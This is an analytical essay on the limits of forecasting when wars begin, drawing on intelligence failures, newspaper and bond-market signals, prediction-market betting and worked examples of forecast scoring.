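A hidden decision and an undecided leader look the same to an outsider, but better intelligence could achieve different things in each case. A hidden decision can leak at any time, whereas forecasts about an undecided leader can improve only up to a point until he chooses, and then very quickly. The American forecasts sharpened in the last fortnight, which would happen in either case because orders to move and attack go out late no matter when the leader decided.

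### October 1973 and October 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Eleven days earlier, King Hussein of Jordan had secretly told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Israel's military intelligence could see large forces on both fronts, but on the day before the war it still rated the probability of an attack as low. Its analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israeli airfields, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed the failure to foresee the attack on the analysts' attachment to this theory.

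A false alarm had made the theory more convincing. In the spring of 1973 Israel received warnings of an Egyptian attack and prepared for war, but Egypt did not attack. The head of military intelligence had called war unlikely then too, and appeared to have been right.

Israel finally got a date from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of a former Egyptian president and a source for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He met the head of Mossad in London late on 5 October and told him the attack would come the next day. Meir's government believed him enough to mobilise, but the attack began at about two in the afternoon, not around sunset as he had indicated. Someone close to the Egyptian leadership could therefore predict the day, but only hours ahead.

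Israel was surprised again on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. In November the *New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for such an assault more than a year before the attack. The roughly 40-page document described the assault in detail, but officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an Israeli intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed her concerns.

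The plan gave no date, so someone who believed it in 2022 would have known how Hamas meant to attack but not when. The *New York Times* later reported, citing minutes of Hamas meetings, that the group's leaders had first intended to attack in the autumn of 2022 but put it off, partly to win support from Iran and Hezbollah. Even a spy who knew everything they intended then might therefore have predicted the attack a year too early.

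In 1973 Israel had evidence that an attack was near and mostly explained it away. In 2023 it had Hamas's detailed attack plan but thought Hamas couldn't carry it out, and the plan didn't include the date anyway. Gartzke argues that war is unpredictable because of what each side cannot know about the other. Israel's failures, however, came partly from officials not believing what they knew, which better judgement could have corrected without any new information.

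But it is easy to overrate the warnings that came before a war, since these cases all became famous because an attack followed. Intelligence agencies seldom publish the occasions when a source named a date and nothing happened, so outsiders cannot tell what share of such warnings are right.

### What newspapers and bond prices gave away

Leaders can hide the date of a war more easily than the dispute behind it, which journalists report. Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, built a weekly index of tension from a century of newspaper articles and compared it with the wars recorded since 1900. The number of reports about conflict rose dramatically before wars began. Using only information available at the time, Chadefaux could predict the start of a war within the next few months "with up to 85% confidence". The reports helped predict wars between states more than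 a year ahead and civil wars six months ahead.

"Up to" means that 85% was the best result. Chadefaux's conference abstract for the same project, *Early Warning Signals for War in the News*, gives figures that are easier to use. The method forecast over 70% of large wars and issued false alarms in 16% of observations. If one observation in a hundred comes shortly before a large war, then in 1,000 observations the method would catch about seven of the ten wars and raise 160 false alarms, so about 4% of its warnings would be right. That is about four times the base rate of 1%, but still too low for a government to mobilise at every warning.

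Some of the reports may also describe the early stages of the war itself. A story about shelling on a border, for example, is partly a record of the event the forecaster is trying to predict. This is less of a problem for news published a year before the war.

Investors follow the news and lose money if they misjudge the risk of war. *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) used government bond yields to estimate the risk of war that investors perceived before conflicts from 1816 to 2007. A bond's yield is the return that investors demand for holding it, and it rises when they fear that the government won't repay. The paper found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war before it started and then reacted with surprise, and that they didn't improve over the period.

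Bond prices can fall sharply when war breaks out even if investors had judged the risk correctly. Suppose a bond will be worth 100 if a crisis ends peacefully and 80 if it ends in war. Investors who correctly see a 10% risk of war will pay 98. If war breaks out, the price drops by 18 and they appear to have misjudged the risk. In the nine crises out of ten that end peacefully, the price rises by 2 and hardly anyone notices. The gains and losses cancel out, so the investors made no mistake on average. Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) raise this issue about Chadefaux's result in *Pricing Conflict Risk*. To tell whether investors misjudged the risk, researchers also need to know how bond prices moved in crises that ended peacefully.

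The example may also explain why a war can shock investors even after newspapers have reported rising tension for a year. News that raises the risk from 1% to 10% is an excellent warning sign, but war remains unlikely. However, *Canary in a Coal Mine* (Hanedar, Göktan and İnce, 2025), a study of bond prices in the years before 1914, suggests that investors anticipated the coming conflicts to some extent.

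### Betting on the date

Bond prices combine the chance of war with its likely cost and timing. On Polymarket, an online exchange, people can bet on the date directly. They buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens by a deadline, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%.

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, examined prices before 208 geopolitical events without publicly scheduled dates, including military strikes, ceasefires, sanctions and meetings. They counted how many of the events traders considered more likely than not before the first online report. For comparison, they did the same for 51 interest-rate decisions, whose dates central banks announce in advance.

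| Time before the first report | Geopolitical events priced at 50% or more | Interest-rate decisions priced at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | Not given |
| One minute | 78% | Not given |

Traders predicted some kinds of event much better than others. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and other diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for military strikes. Fan and colleagues found that talks remained much easier to predict than strikes after they allowed for differences in deadlines and trading volume. This is consistent with secrecy being the problem, since governments usually announce meetings and conceal planned attacks.

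Secrecy can make the date of an attack hard to predict, but it is a weaker explanation for ceasefires, which also had a median price of 32 cents. A ceasefire needs both sides to agree, and its date may still be undecided a day beforehand.

Looking only at events that happened makes traders seem worse than they were. If they correctly give 30% to each of a hundred possible strikes, about 30 will happen, and all 30 will count as misses. Fan and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms. They tested how well prices warned of an event within seven days, using every day on which traders could bet on at least two deadlines for it. Such an event followed on 3.9% of those days. When they set the warning threshold to catch half of these cases, only 26.5% of the warnings were right, but that was still much more informative than the base rate.

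### Twenty-five bets on one strike

The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, 25 Polymarket contracts with different deadlines were still trading. Traders expected an attack, but probably not within the week. They put the chance of an American strike at 20% by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by the end of the year.

They had made the opposite mistake in January, when the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents and then paid nothing. The contract for 28 February had fallen to 7 cents the day before the real strike.

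The fall from 20% to 7% came mostly from the deadline getting closer. A 20% chance spread over about eight days is a little under 3% a day, and a 7% chance spread over about two days is roughly 3.6% a day. Traders were treating the timing of the strike as close to random. They thought it about as likely to come on any one day as on the next, and a week of news barely changed their estimate.

Fan and colleagues studied 282 sets of contracts, each covering the same event with different deadlines. They separated the information in prices about *whether* an event would happen from the information about *when*, and measured both in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. On an average day, prices supplied 0.25 bits about whether and 0.04 bits about when. Only about an eighth of the information concerned timing, and the margin of error for that amount included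 zero. Nearly all the timing information appeared on days when traders already thought the event would probably happen.

For 50 events, the researchers also looked for the date that prices implied the day before the event, meaning the earliest deadline priced at 50 cents or more. In 42 cases there was such a date, but it was typically 18 days too late, and it fell within three days of the event in only 11. For the other eight events, traders didn't give any deadline a 50% chance.

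### Gamblers who may have known

*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that together made about $1.2 million on the February strike, after buying contracts for as little as 10 cents. One account made about $553,000. It placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when prices implied a 17% chance of a strike.

A similar bet had paid off when the United States attacked Iran's nuclear site at Fordow in June 2025. Der Standard's *Profiting from War* reports that one user bet nearly $9,000, at odds of about ten to one, that an American airstrike would happen before midnight, and won more than $100,000.

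The best-documented case concerns the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier who had helped to plan it. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*, he opened an account on about 26 December, bet about $33,034 on outcomes such as Maduro losing power by the end of January, and made a profit of $409,881. He has said he is innocent. If the allegations are true, he got back over $13 for every dollar he bet, so other traders had put the chance of those outcomes at roughly 7%. Someone with access to the plan would have known they were close to certain, apart from the risk that the operation would fail or be cancelled.

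Lucky gamblers also make large profits, so Mitts and Ofir looked for a wider pattern. They screened more than 93,000 markets for unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets, and flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. But they screened partly for profitability, which would raise the win rate even if every bettor were honest, unless their test fully allowed for this. They acknowledge that they can't see what any trader knew and may have flagged some coincidences.

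Other work also suggests that prices owe most of their accuracy to a small group of traders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that Gómez-Cram and colleagues traced most of the new information in Polymarket prices to 3.14% of accounts, and identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information.

Those bets did little to help other people predict the date, even though they were public. Fan and colleagues found that recent buying by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing added nothing useful to the current price in predicting an event within one to three days. An insider's bet looks much like a reckless gambler's until the result is known, and there are far more reckless gamblers.

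### Forecasters without secrets

Skilled forecasters who rely on public information might do better than the average trader. From January to April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a contest between ten of its best human forecasters and ten of the best automated ones, which use AI models to research a question and estimate a probability. On the 99 questions both teams answered, the automated team scored 1.25 points lower on average, a difference well within the margin of error. In the second quarter of 2025, it had been 20 points behind.

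On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of one team's probability for the correct answer divided by the other's. A gap of 1.25 points means if the humans gave the correct answer a probability of 60%, the automated team typically gave it a little over 59%. With a gap of 20 points, the automated team would have given it about 49%.

The contest shows that software can now forecast about as well as very good people, but it provides little evidence about forecasting war. Its categories included geopolitics and nuclear risks, yet the published examples cover topics like car deliveries and petrol prices, and Metaculus doesn't give separate results for conflict. The scores also compare the teams only with each other, so two forecasters who both gave a secret attack a 5% chance would tie even though neither foresaw it. If the remaining obstacle is information that leaders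 hide, better reasoning about public news should make forecasters more alike without making them much better at predicting the date.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Western governments published their intelligence about Ukraine partly to prevent the invasion they were predicting. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said in Stars and Stripes (2022) that NATO hoped to reduce the risk of an invasion by exposing Russian attempts to invent a pretext for one. If Putin had backed down, the Americans would have been accused of raising another false alarm, and the French and Germans would have seemed right that he was bluffing.

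Chadefaux suggests that such effects may help explain why wars so often surprise investors. A war that people predict may be less likely to happen, so the wars that do happen are more often ones that nobody predicted. Suppose analysts correctly judge that 100 crises each carry a 60% risk of war and another 100 each carry a 5% risk. If nobody acts on these warnings, there will be about 65 wars, and only 5 will come from the low-risk crises. If governments use the warnings to cut the risk in the dangerous crises to 10%, there will be about 15 wars, and 5 of them, or a third, will be surprises. The analysts will also look badly calibrated, because about 10 wars will occur where they forecast 60, even though their warnings prevented about 50.

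A warning can also help cause a war. Some NATO members feared in November 2021 that a strong response would provoke Russia into attacking, and British officials worried about giving Russia an excuse to invade. President Zelensky suspected that Russia was using the alarm as a weapon, because panic could wreck Ukraine's economy and bring the country down without an invasion.

Bets by insiders could have the same effect. If, an hour before the strike on Iran, their bets had pushed the price of a contract on it to 90 cents, Iranian commanders could have noticed and moved people or weapons, and American planners might have called off the attack. Attackers and their targets would soon be watching any public market that reliably revealed secret attacks.

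As Gleditsch argues, outcomes depend on policy, so forecasters may be able to improve their predictions by thinking about how governments make decisions. An analyst could give two probabilities of war, such as 60% if nobody intervenes and 10% if a mediator gets both sides talking. That would be more useful to a government than a single number, but in any one crisis only one of the two forecasts can be tested.

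## How accurate a forecast could be on each view

In an invented example, 200 countries are at peace at the start of a year. The risk that an armed conflict starts that year is 10% in 20 of them and 0.5% in the other 180. A forecaster knows all of these risks exactly, and nobody can know anything more. With these numbers, we can calculate how good the forecaster's record would look and how much it could improve with better information.

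### The best possible forecast can look poor

In an average year, the 20 dangerous countries have 20 × 0.10 = 2 onsets and the other 180 have 180 × 0.005 = 0.9. That makes 2.9 onsets, a base rate of 1.45%.

If the forecaster warns of war in all 20 countries, the warnings catch 2 of the 2.9 onsets, or 69%. But the other 18 countries stay at peace, so 90% of the warnings are false.

The AUC is the average score over all pairs of one country that has an onset and one that doesn't. An average year has 2.9 × 197.1, or about 572, such pairs. A pair scores one if the forecaster gave the country with the onset the higher risk, a half if both had the same risk, and zero otherwise.

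| Country with the onset | Country without one | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 | One of the 180 | 358.2 | 358.2 |
| One of the 20 | One of the 20 | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| One of the 180 | One of the 180 | 161.2 | 80.6 |
| One of the 180 | One of the 20 | 16.2 | 0 |

The credit comes to 456.8, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an AUC of 0.80.

For the Brier score, a correct 10% forecast has an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A correct forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p). Over all 200 countries, the total is 20 × 0.09 + 180 × 0.004975 = 2.70. Forecasting the base rate for every country would give a total of 200 × 0.0145 × 0.9855 = 2.86. Perfect knowledge of the risks therefore lowers the Brier score by only about 6%.

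The share of forecasts that turn out right is an even worse guide. Predicting peace everywhere is right 98.6% of the time, or almost 99.9% for single-month forecasts. Warning about the 20 countries is right only 90.6% of the time, because it avoids two misses but adds 18 false alarms. A warning raises this figure only when a country's risk is above 50%, so a forecaster trying to maximize it would not warn about any of these countries.

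### What better information could add

Now suppose that the 20 countries actually differ in risk, and someone with better information can see that four of them have a 40% risk and the other 16 have a 2.5% risk. The expected number of onsets among them is still 1.6 + 0.4 = 2, but the total squared error falls to 4 × 0.24 + 16 × 0.0244 + 180 × 0.004975 = 2.25, which is 21% lower than the error from forecasting the base rate.

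| What the forecaster knows | Improvement in the Brier score over the base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 0% | 0.50 |
| Which 20 countries have a 10% risk | 6% | 0.80 |
| Which four of the 20 have a 40% risk | 21% | 0.82 |
| Which of the 20 will have an onset | 69% | 0.86 |
| Which of all 200 will have an onset | 100% | 1.00 |

The AUC hardly changes when the forecaster learns about the four countries, although the Brier improvement more than triples. Most pairs consist of a dangerous country and one of the 180 quiet ones, and the forecaster already ranked those pairs as well as possible. Researchers who used only AUC might conclude that the new information was nearly worthless.

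In the fourth row, the forecaster has nearly perfect inside information about each of the 20 dangerous countries. This still leaves 31% of the error, because almost a third of the onsets occur in other countries.

Even if a crisis is as likely as a coin toss to end in war, as Gartzke expected, a forecast could still be fairly good, because researchers may be able to anticipate the crisis itself. Suppose that four of the 20 countries are heading for a crisis with an even chance of war, and that the other 16 have no risk. A forecaster who could identify the four in January would improve on the base rate by 34%. Identifying them is difficult because many crises begin later in the year.

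Real crises differ in their risk of war, and some of the differences are visible. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) gives figures from the International Crisis Behavior project, which records cases where leaders saw a serious threat, had limited time to respond and faced a real possibility of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, 17% reached full-scale war and another quarter or so led to serious clashes.

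| How the crisis began, or what was at stake | Share that led to serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| It began with a violent act | 61% |
| It began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilisation | 19% |
| It began with words, or a political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders thought the country's existence was at stake | 69% |
| Leaders thought less was at stake | 37% |

These figures imply that about half of the crises began with violence, and that knowing how a crisis began would improve the Brier score by about 16% over giving every crisis the same risk. That improvement is probably overstated, since a crisis that starts with shooting is already partway to a serious clash. The rates also come from past crises rather than from forecasts of new ones. Still, the range from 19% to 69% is evidence against treating all crises as equally likely to lead to serious fighting.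 Even crises in the most dangerous group often stopped short of it.

### Why both camps can cite the same model

Both sides could accurately cite the same forecasts. A scholar who thinks war is predictable could point out that the first forecaster caught 69% of onsets by flagging a tenth of the countries. A sceptic could reply that nine out of ten alarms were false and that the forecasts barely beat the base rate.

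They could also disagree about why the forecasts weren't better. In one possible world, all 20 dangerous countries really have a 10% risk, and chance decides which of them go to war. In a second, four have a 40% risk and 16 have a 2.5% risk. In a third, leaders in two of the countries have already decided to fight, and leaders in the other 18 have decided not to. A forecaster who can't see these differences would give each country a 10% risk in all three worlds, and the forecasts would have the same average Brier score, AUC and calibration.

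One model's record therefore can't show which view is right. The AUC of 0.80 is close to what Mueller and Rauh achieved with news reports for countries long at peace. Their model might be nearly as accurate as any forecast could be, or it might be missing one fact that would separate the four countries from the 16.

### Reducible and irreducible error

Statisticians commonly divide a forecaster's squared error into two parts, which *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) calls *irreducible error* and *learning error*. Irreducible error arises because cases that look identical in the data turn out differently. Learning error arises because the forecaster assigns the wrong probability to a group of identical-looking cases.

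In the 200-country example, the first forecaster's error of 2.70 is all irreducible. Suppose a second forecaster picks the same 20 countries but gives each a 20% risk instead of 10%. This adds a learning error of 0.10² = 0.01 for each of those countries, or 0.2 in all. The total is then 2.90, which is worse than the 2.86 from using the base rate everywhere. The second forecaster's AUC is still 0.80, since the order of the countries hasn't changed. When the best possible improvement over the base rate is so small, even a moderate mistake in the probabilities can cancel it.

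More records of the same kind reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Suppose a forecaster knows which group each country belongs to and estimates each group's risk from past onsets. The average improvement over the base rate is 2.4% with one year of records and 5.4% with ten years. Unlimited records would raise it only to 5.7%.

New kinds of information can reduce irreducible error, but they also give the forecaster more to learn. Splitting the 20 countries into two groups means estimating three risks instead of two, which nearly triples the learning error when there is only one year of records. The split is still well worth making here, but a real model may have hundreds of variables. Lundberg and colleagues examined a contest to predict American teenagers' school grades from 12,942 pieces of information about each child's first nine years, using data on only 2,121 children. The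 best entry reduced the squared error by 19% compared with predicting the average grade for everyone.

The researchers then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. One girl's father had died after the last survey available to the forecasters. Another girl had chosen "not very close", the worst answer possible, to describe her relationship with her mother, but the survey didn't record that the two physically fought. Forecasters of war have similar problems when a coup follows the forecast or a dataset records only that two governments have "poor" relations.

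School grades don't seem to be an unusual case, judging by the title of another study, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026).

"Irreducible" is a misleading name for this kind of error, because in the 200-country example it fell from 2.70 to 2.25 once someone learned which four countries were most dangerous. Yan and Rahal (2024) object to the term for this reason in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They divide error into four parts. Three come from a model of the wrong form, a badly measured outcome, and missing or badly measured causes, and these can be reduced, at least in theory. The fourth is true randomness. They argue that nobody can measure the fourth part until the other three are gone, and that nobody can know when that is. If they are right, a scholar who finds war hard to predict with present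 data cannot conclude that it is unpredictable.

Forecasters can still give honest probabilities. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that a forecaster can state the full range of likely outcomes without first working out how much of the uncertainty is due to chance.

### A ceiling that someone could estimate

Researchers have estimated the greatest accuracy that forecasts of births could reach, because doctors know a good deal about the role of chance in them. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used a survey of about 1,400 people whose later births were known. Others used government records on the whole population, which gave them about four million people to learn from.

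The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of events caught and has a maximum of 1. The best model using the survey scored 0.76, and the best using government records scored 0.59. The gap shrinks to 0.63 against 0.59 if births are made equally common in both groups, but the government records still had no advantage, even though they covered thousands of times more people.

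The survey had asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple model using only these answers scored 0.64, and most of the contest entries using the survey scored no higher. When the organisers removed these answers from two of the best models, the models' scores dropped substantially, and the other survey questions couldn't make up for the loss.

Sivak and colleagues estimated the best possible score for the survey by simulating a population in which everyone knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it. Chance decided only how long conception took, whether a pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. The best possible score was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births came from failed contraception. So chance explains only part of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score.

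The contest supports the idea that intentions can matter more than large amounts of background data. But leaders planning a war have strong reasons to lie about it, unlike people telling a survey about their plans for a family. War also has no equivalent of reproductive medicine, so nobody knows how often a leader who intends to attack in March is still at peace in April, and nobody can run the same simulation.

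Very different methods in the contest reached almost the same score on the government records, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Someone with only those records might have mistaken this plateau for the limit on how well births can be predicted. But when the organisers combined the records with the survey, they got a higher score than with the survey alone.

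A low score doesn't prove that a forecast can be improved either. A forecaster who knows everything that can be known, and flags the 20 dangerous countries, still gets an F1 of only 0.17.

### The effect of the horizon

If a country has a constant 10% risk of war breaking out each year, the chance of at least one outbreak in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A forecaster could reasonably predict a war within the decade but would have no basis for singling out a particular year, because every year that begins in peace carries the same 10% risk.

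The same knowledge therefore produces very different results depending on the period of the forecast.

| Period | Risk in each of the 20 countries | False alarms if all 20 get a warning | Improvement in the Brier score over the base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.9% | 99% | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| One year | 10% | 90% | 6% | 0.80 |
| Ten years | 65% | 35% | 34% | 0.78 |

The forecaster has the same information in every row. Someone can make war look predictable by choosing a long period, or random by choosing a short one. Yan and Rahal similarly note that asking *whether* someone will have a child instead of *when* changes how much of the error is due to chance.

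A forecast for the next ten years covers a longer period, in which war has more time to break out. A forecast for one year a decade from now covers only that year, but has to allow for everything that might change before then. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions about people's lives to be better when they look only a very short time ahead, such as a single day, because less can happen before the outcome. In the 200-country example the risks never change, so a forecast for a year a decade away would be as accurate as one for next year. In reality, some of the 20 countries would become safer over ten years and some of the 180 would become more dangerous.

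### When a 10% alarm is worth acting on

A government doesn't need to believe that war is likely before it acts. Acting pays if

cost of acting < risk of war × chance that acting prevents it × damage from the war

Mueller and Rauh give the example of a war that does $100 billion of damage and an intervention that costs $1 billion and works one time in four. If the risk of war is 10%, the expected saving is 0.10 × 0.25 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion, so acting is worthwhile even though nine alarms out of ten are false. The lowest risk worth acting on is $1 billion/(0.25 × $100 billion), or 4%. If the intervention works only one time in 20, this threshold rises to 20%, and a 10% risk isn't worth acting on. The best thresholds Mueller and Rauh found when testing their own forecasts were similar, at 4.7% and about 20%.

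The table shows what better information would be worth in the 200-country example at the same prices. It gives the average yearly saving, after subtracting the cost of the interventions, if the government intervenes only where the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

| What the government knows | Saving if one intervention in four works | Saving if one in 20 works |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 0 | 0 |
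| Which 20 countries have a 10% risk | $30 billion | 0 |
| Which four of the 20 have a 40% risk | $36 billion | $4 billion |
| Which of the 20 will have an onset | $48 billion | $8 billion |
| Which of all 200 will have an onset | About $70 billion | About $12 billion |

If the government knows only the base rate, it does best not to intervene, because intervening everywhere would cost $200 billion and save $72.5 billion. But a forecast can score poorly and still be useful. One that improves the Brier score by only 6% would achieve more than 40% of the savings possible with perfect foresight, as long as one intervention in four works.

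Knowing which four countries are the most dangerous would be worth up to $6 billion a year if interventions work well, and up to $4 billion if they work badly. Learning how to prevent wars might be a better investment. A government that knows only the list of 20 would save $30 billion a year by raising its success rate from one in 20 to one in four, whereas perfect foresight with the weak intervention would save only about $12 billion.

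These amounts depend heavily on the assumed costs. The table assumes that intervention costs $1 billion a year, while Mueller and Rauh assume $1 billion a month. At $12 billion a year, acting would pay only if the risk was at least 48%, even with the better intervention. The assumed damage of $100 billion per onset may also be too high. Mueller and Rauh report that acting on their forecasts would have saved over $1 trillion with weak interventions and $13 trillion with effective ones, but in their data an onset can be a single death. At $100 billion each, their 2,112 onsets would have done $211 trillion of damage, which is more than the world produces in a year, and most of these outbreaks were far smaller than the war in Syria. If an intervention costs $1 billion and works one time in four, a 10% alarm is worth acting on only if the average onset does more than $40 billion of damage.

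An intervention costs money and can also provoke a war. If it succeeds, the correct warning that prompted it becomes what *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of forecasts that affect what they predict, calls a self-negating prediction. If a government intervenes in all 20 dangerous countries and prevents a quarter of the wars, the number of onsets there falls from 2 to 1.5. False alarms rise from 90% to 92.5% of warnings, and the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.77.

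### What money could buy, and what a forecaster could claim

If war is random in principle, no forecaster can do better than the 6% improvement. Research might still correct a forecaster's mistaken estimates of the risks, but no dataset or spy could reveal which of the 20 countries will fight.

If war is random only to outsiders, more public data would not get forecasts past the same limit on accuracy, but information from a well-placed spy might. The government should then spend its money on intelligence, mostly in countries already known to be dangerous, and expect forecasts to improve most shortly before the fighting starts.

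If the problem is poor measurement, better public data should gradually help separate the four countries from the 16, but it would have to be a new kind of data. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* found that slow-changing background conditions often add little to forecasts that already use a record of recent violence, so more detailed figures on national income would probably help little.

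On all three views, a forecaster with only today's information could say that there is a 95% chance of at least one onset among the 200 countries this year, and an 88% chance of at least one among the 20 riskiest. Each of those 20 is about 20 times as likely to have an onset as each of the others. But the forecaster couldn't say that any particular country will be at war by December, since none has a risk above 10%.

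Anyone who thinks war is already more predictable than this should be willing to name countries and give higher probabilities, which could be checked within a few years. Suppose a team names four countries each year and gives each a 40% risk, while a sceptic puts the risk at 10%. Over five years the team would make 20 forecasts and expect eight onsets, while the sceptic would expect two. If they agree beforehand that five or more onsets will count as a win for the team, whoever is right has only about a 5% chance of losing.

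The sceptic would find it much harder to prove that nobody can do better than 10%. The team's failure would show only that its information wasn't good enough, and another team could try later with a different source.
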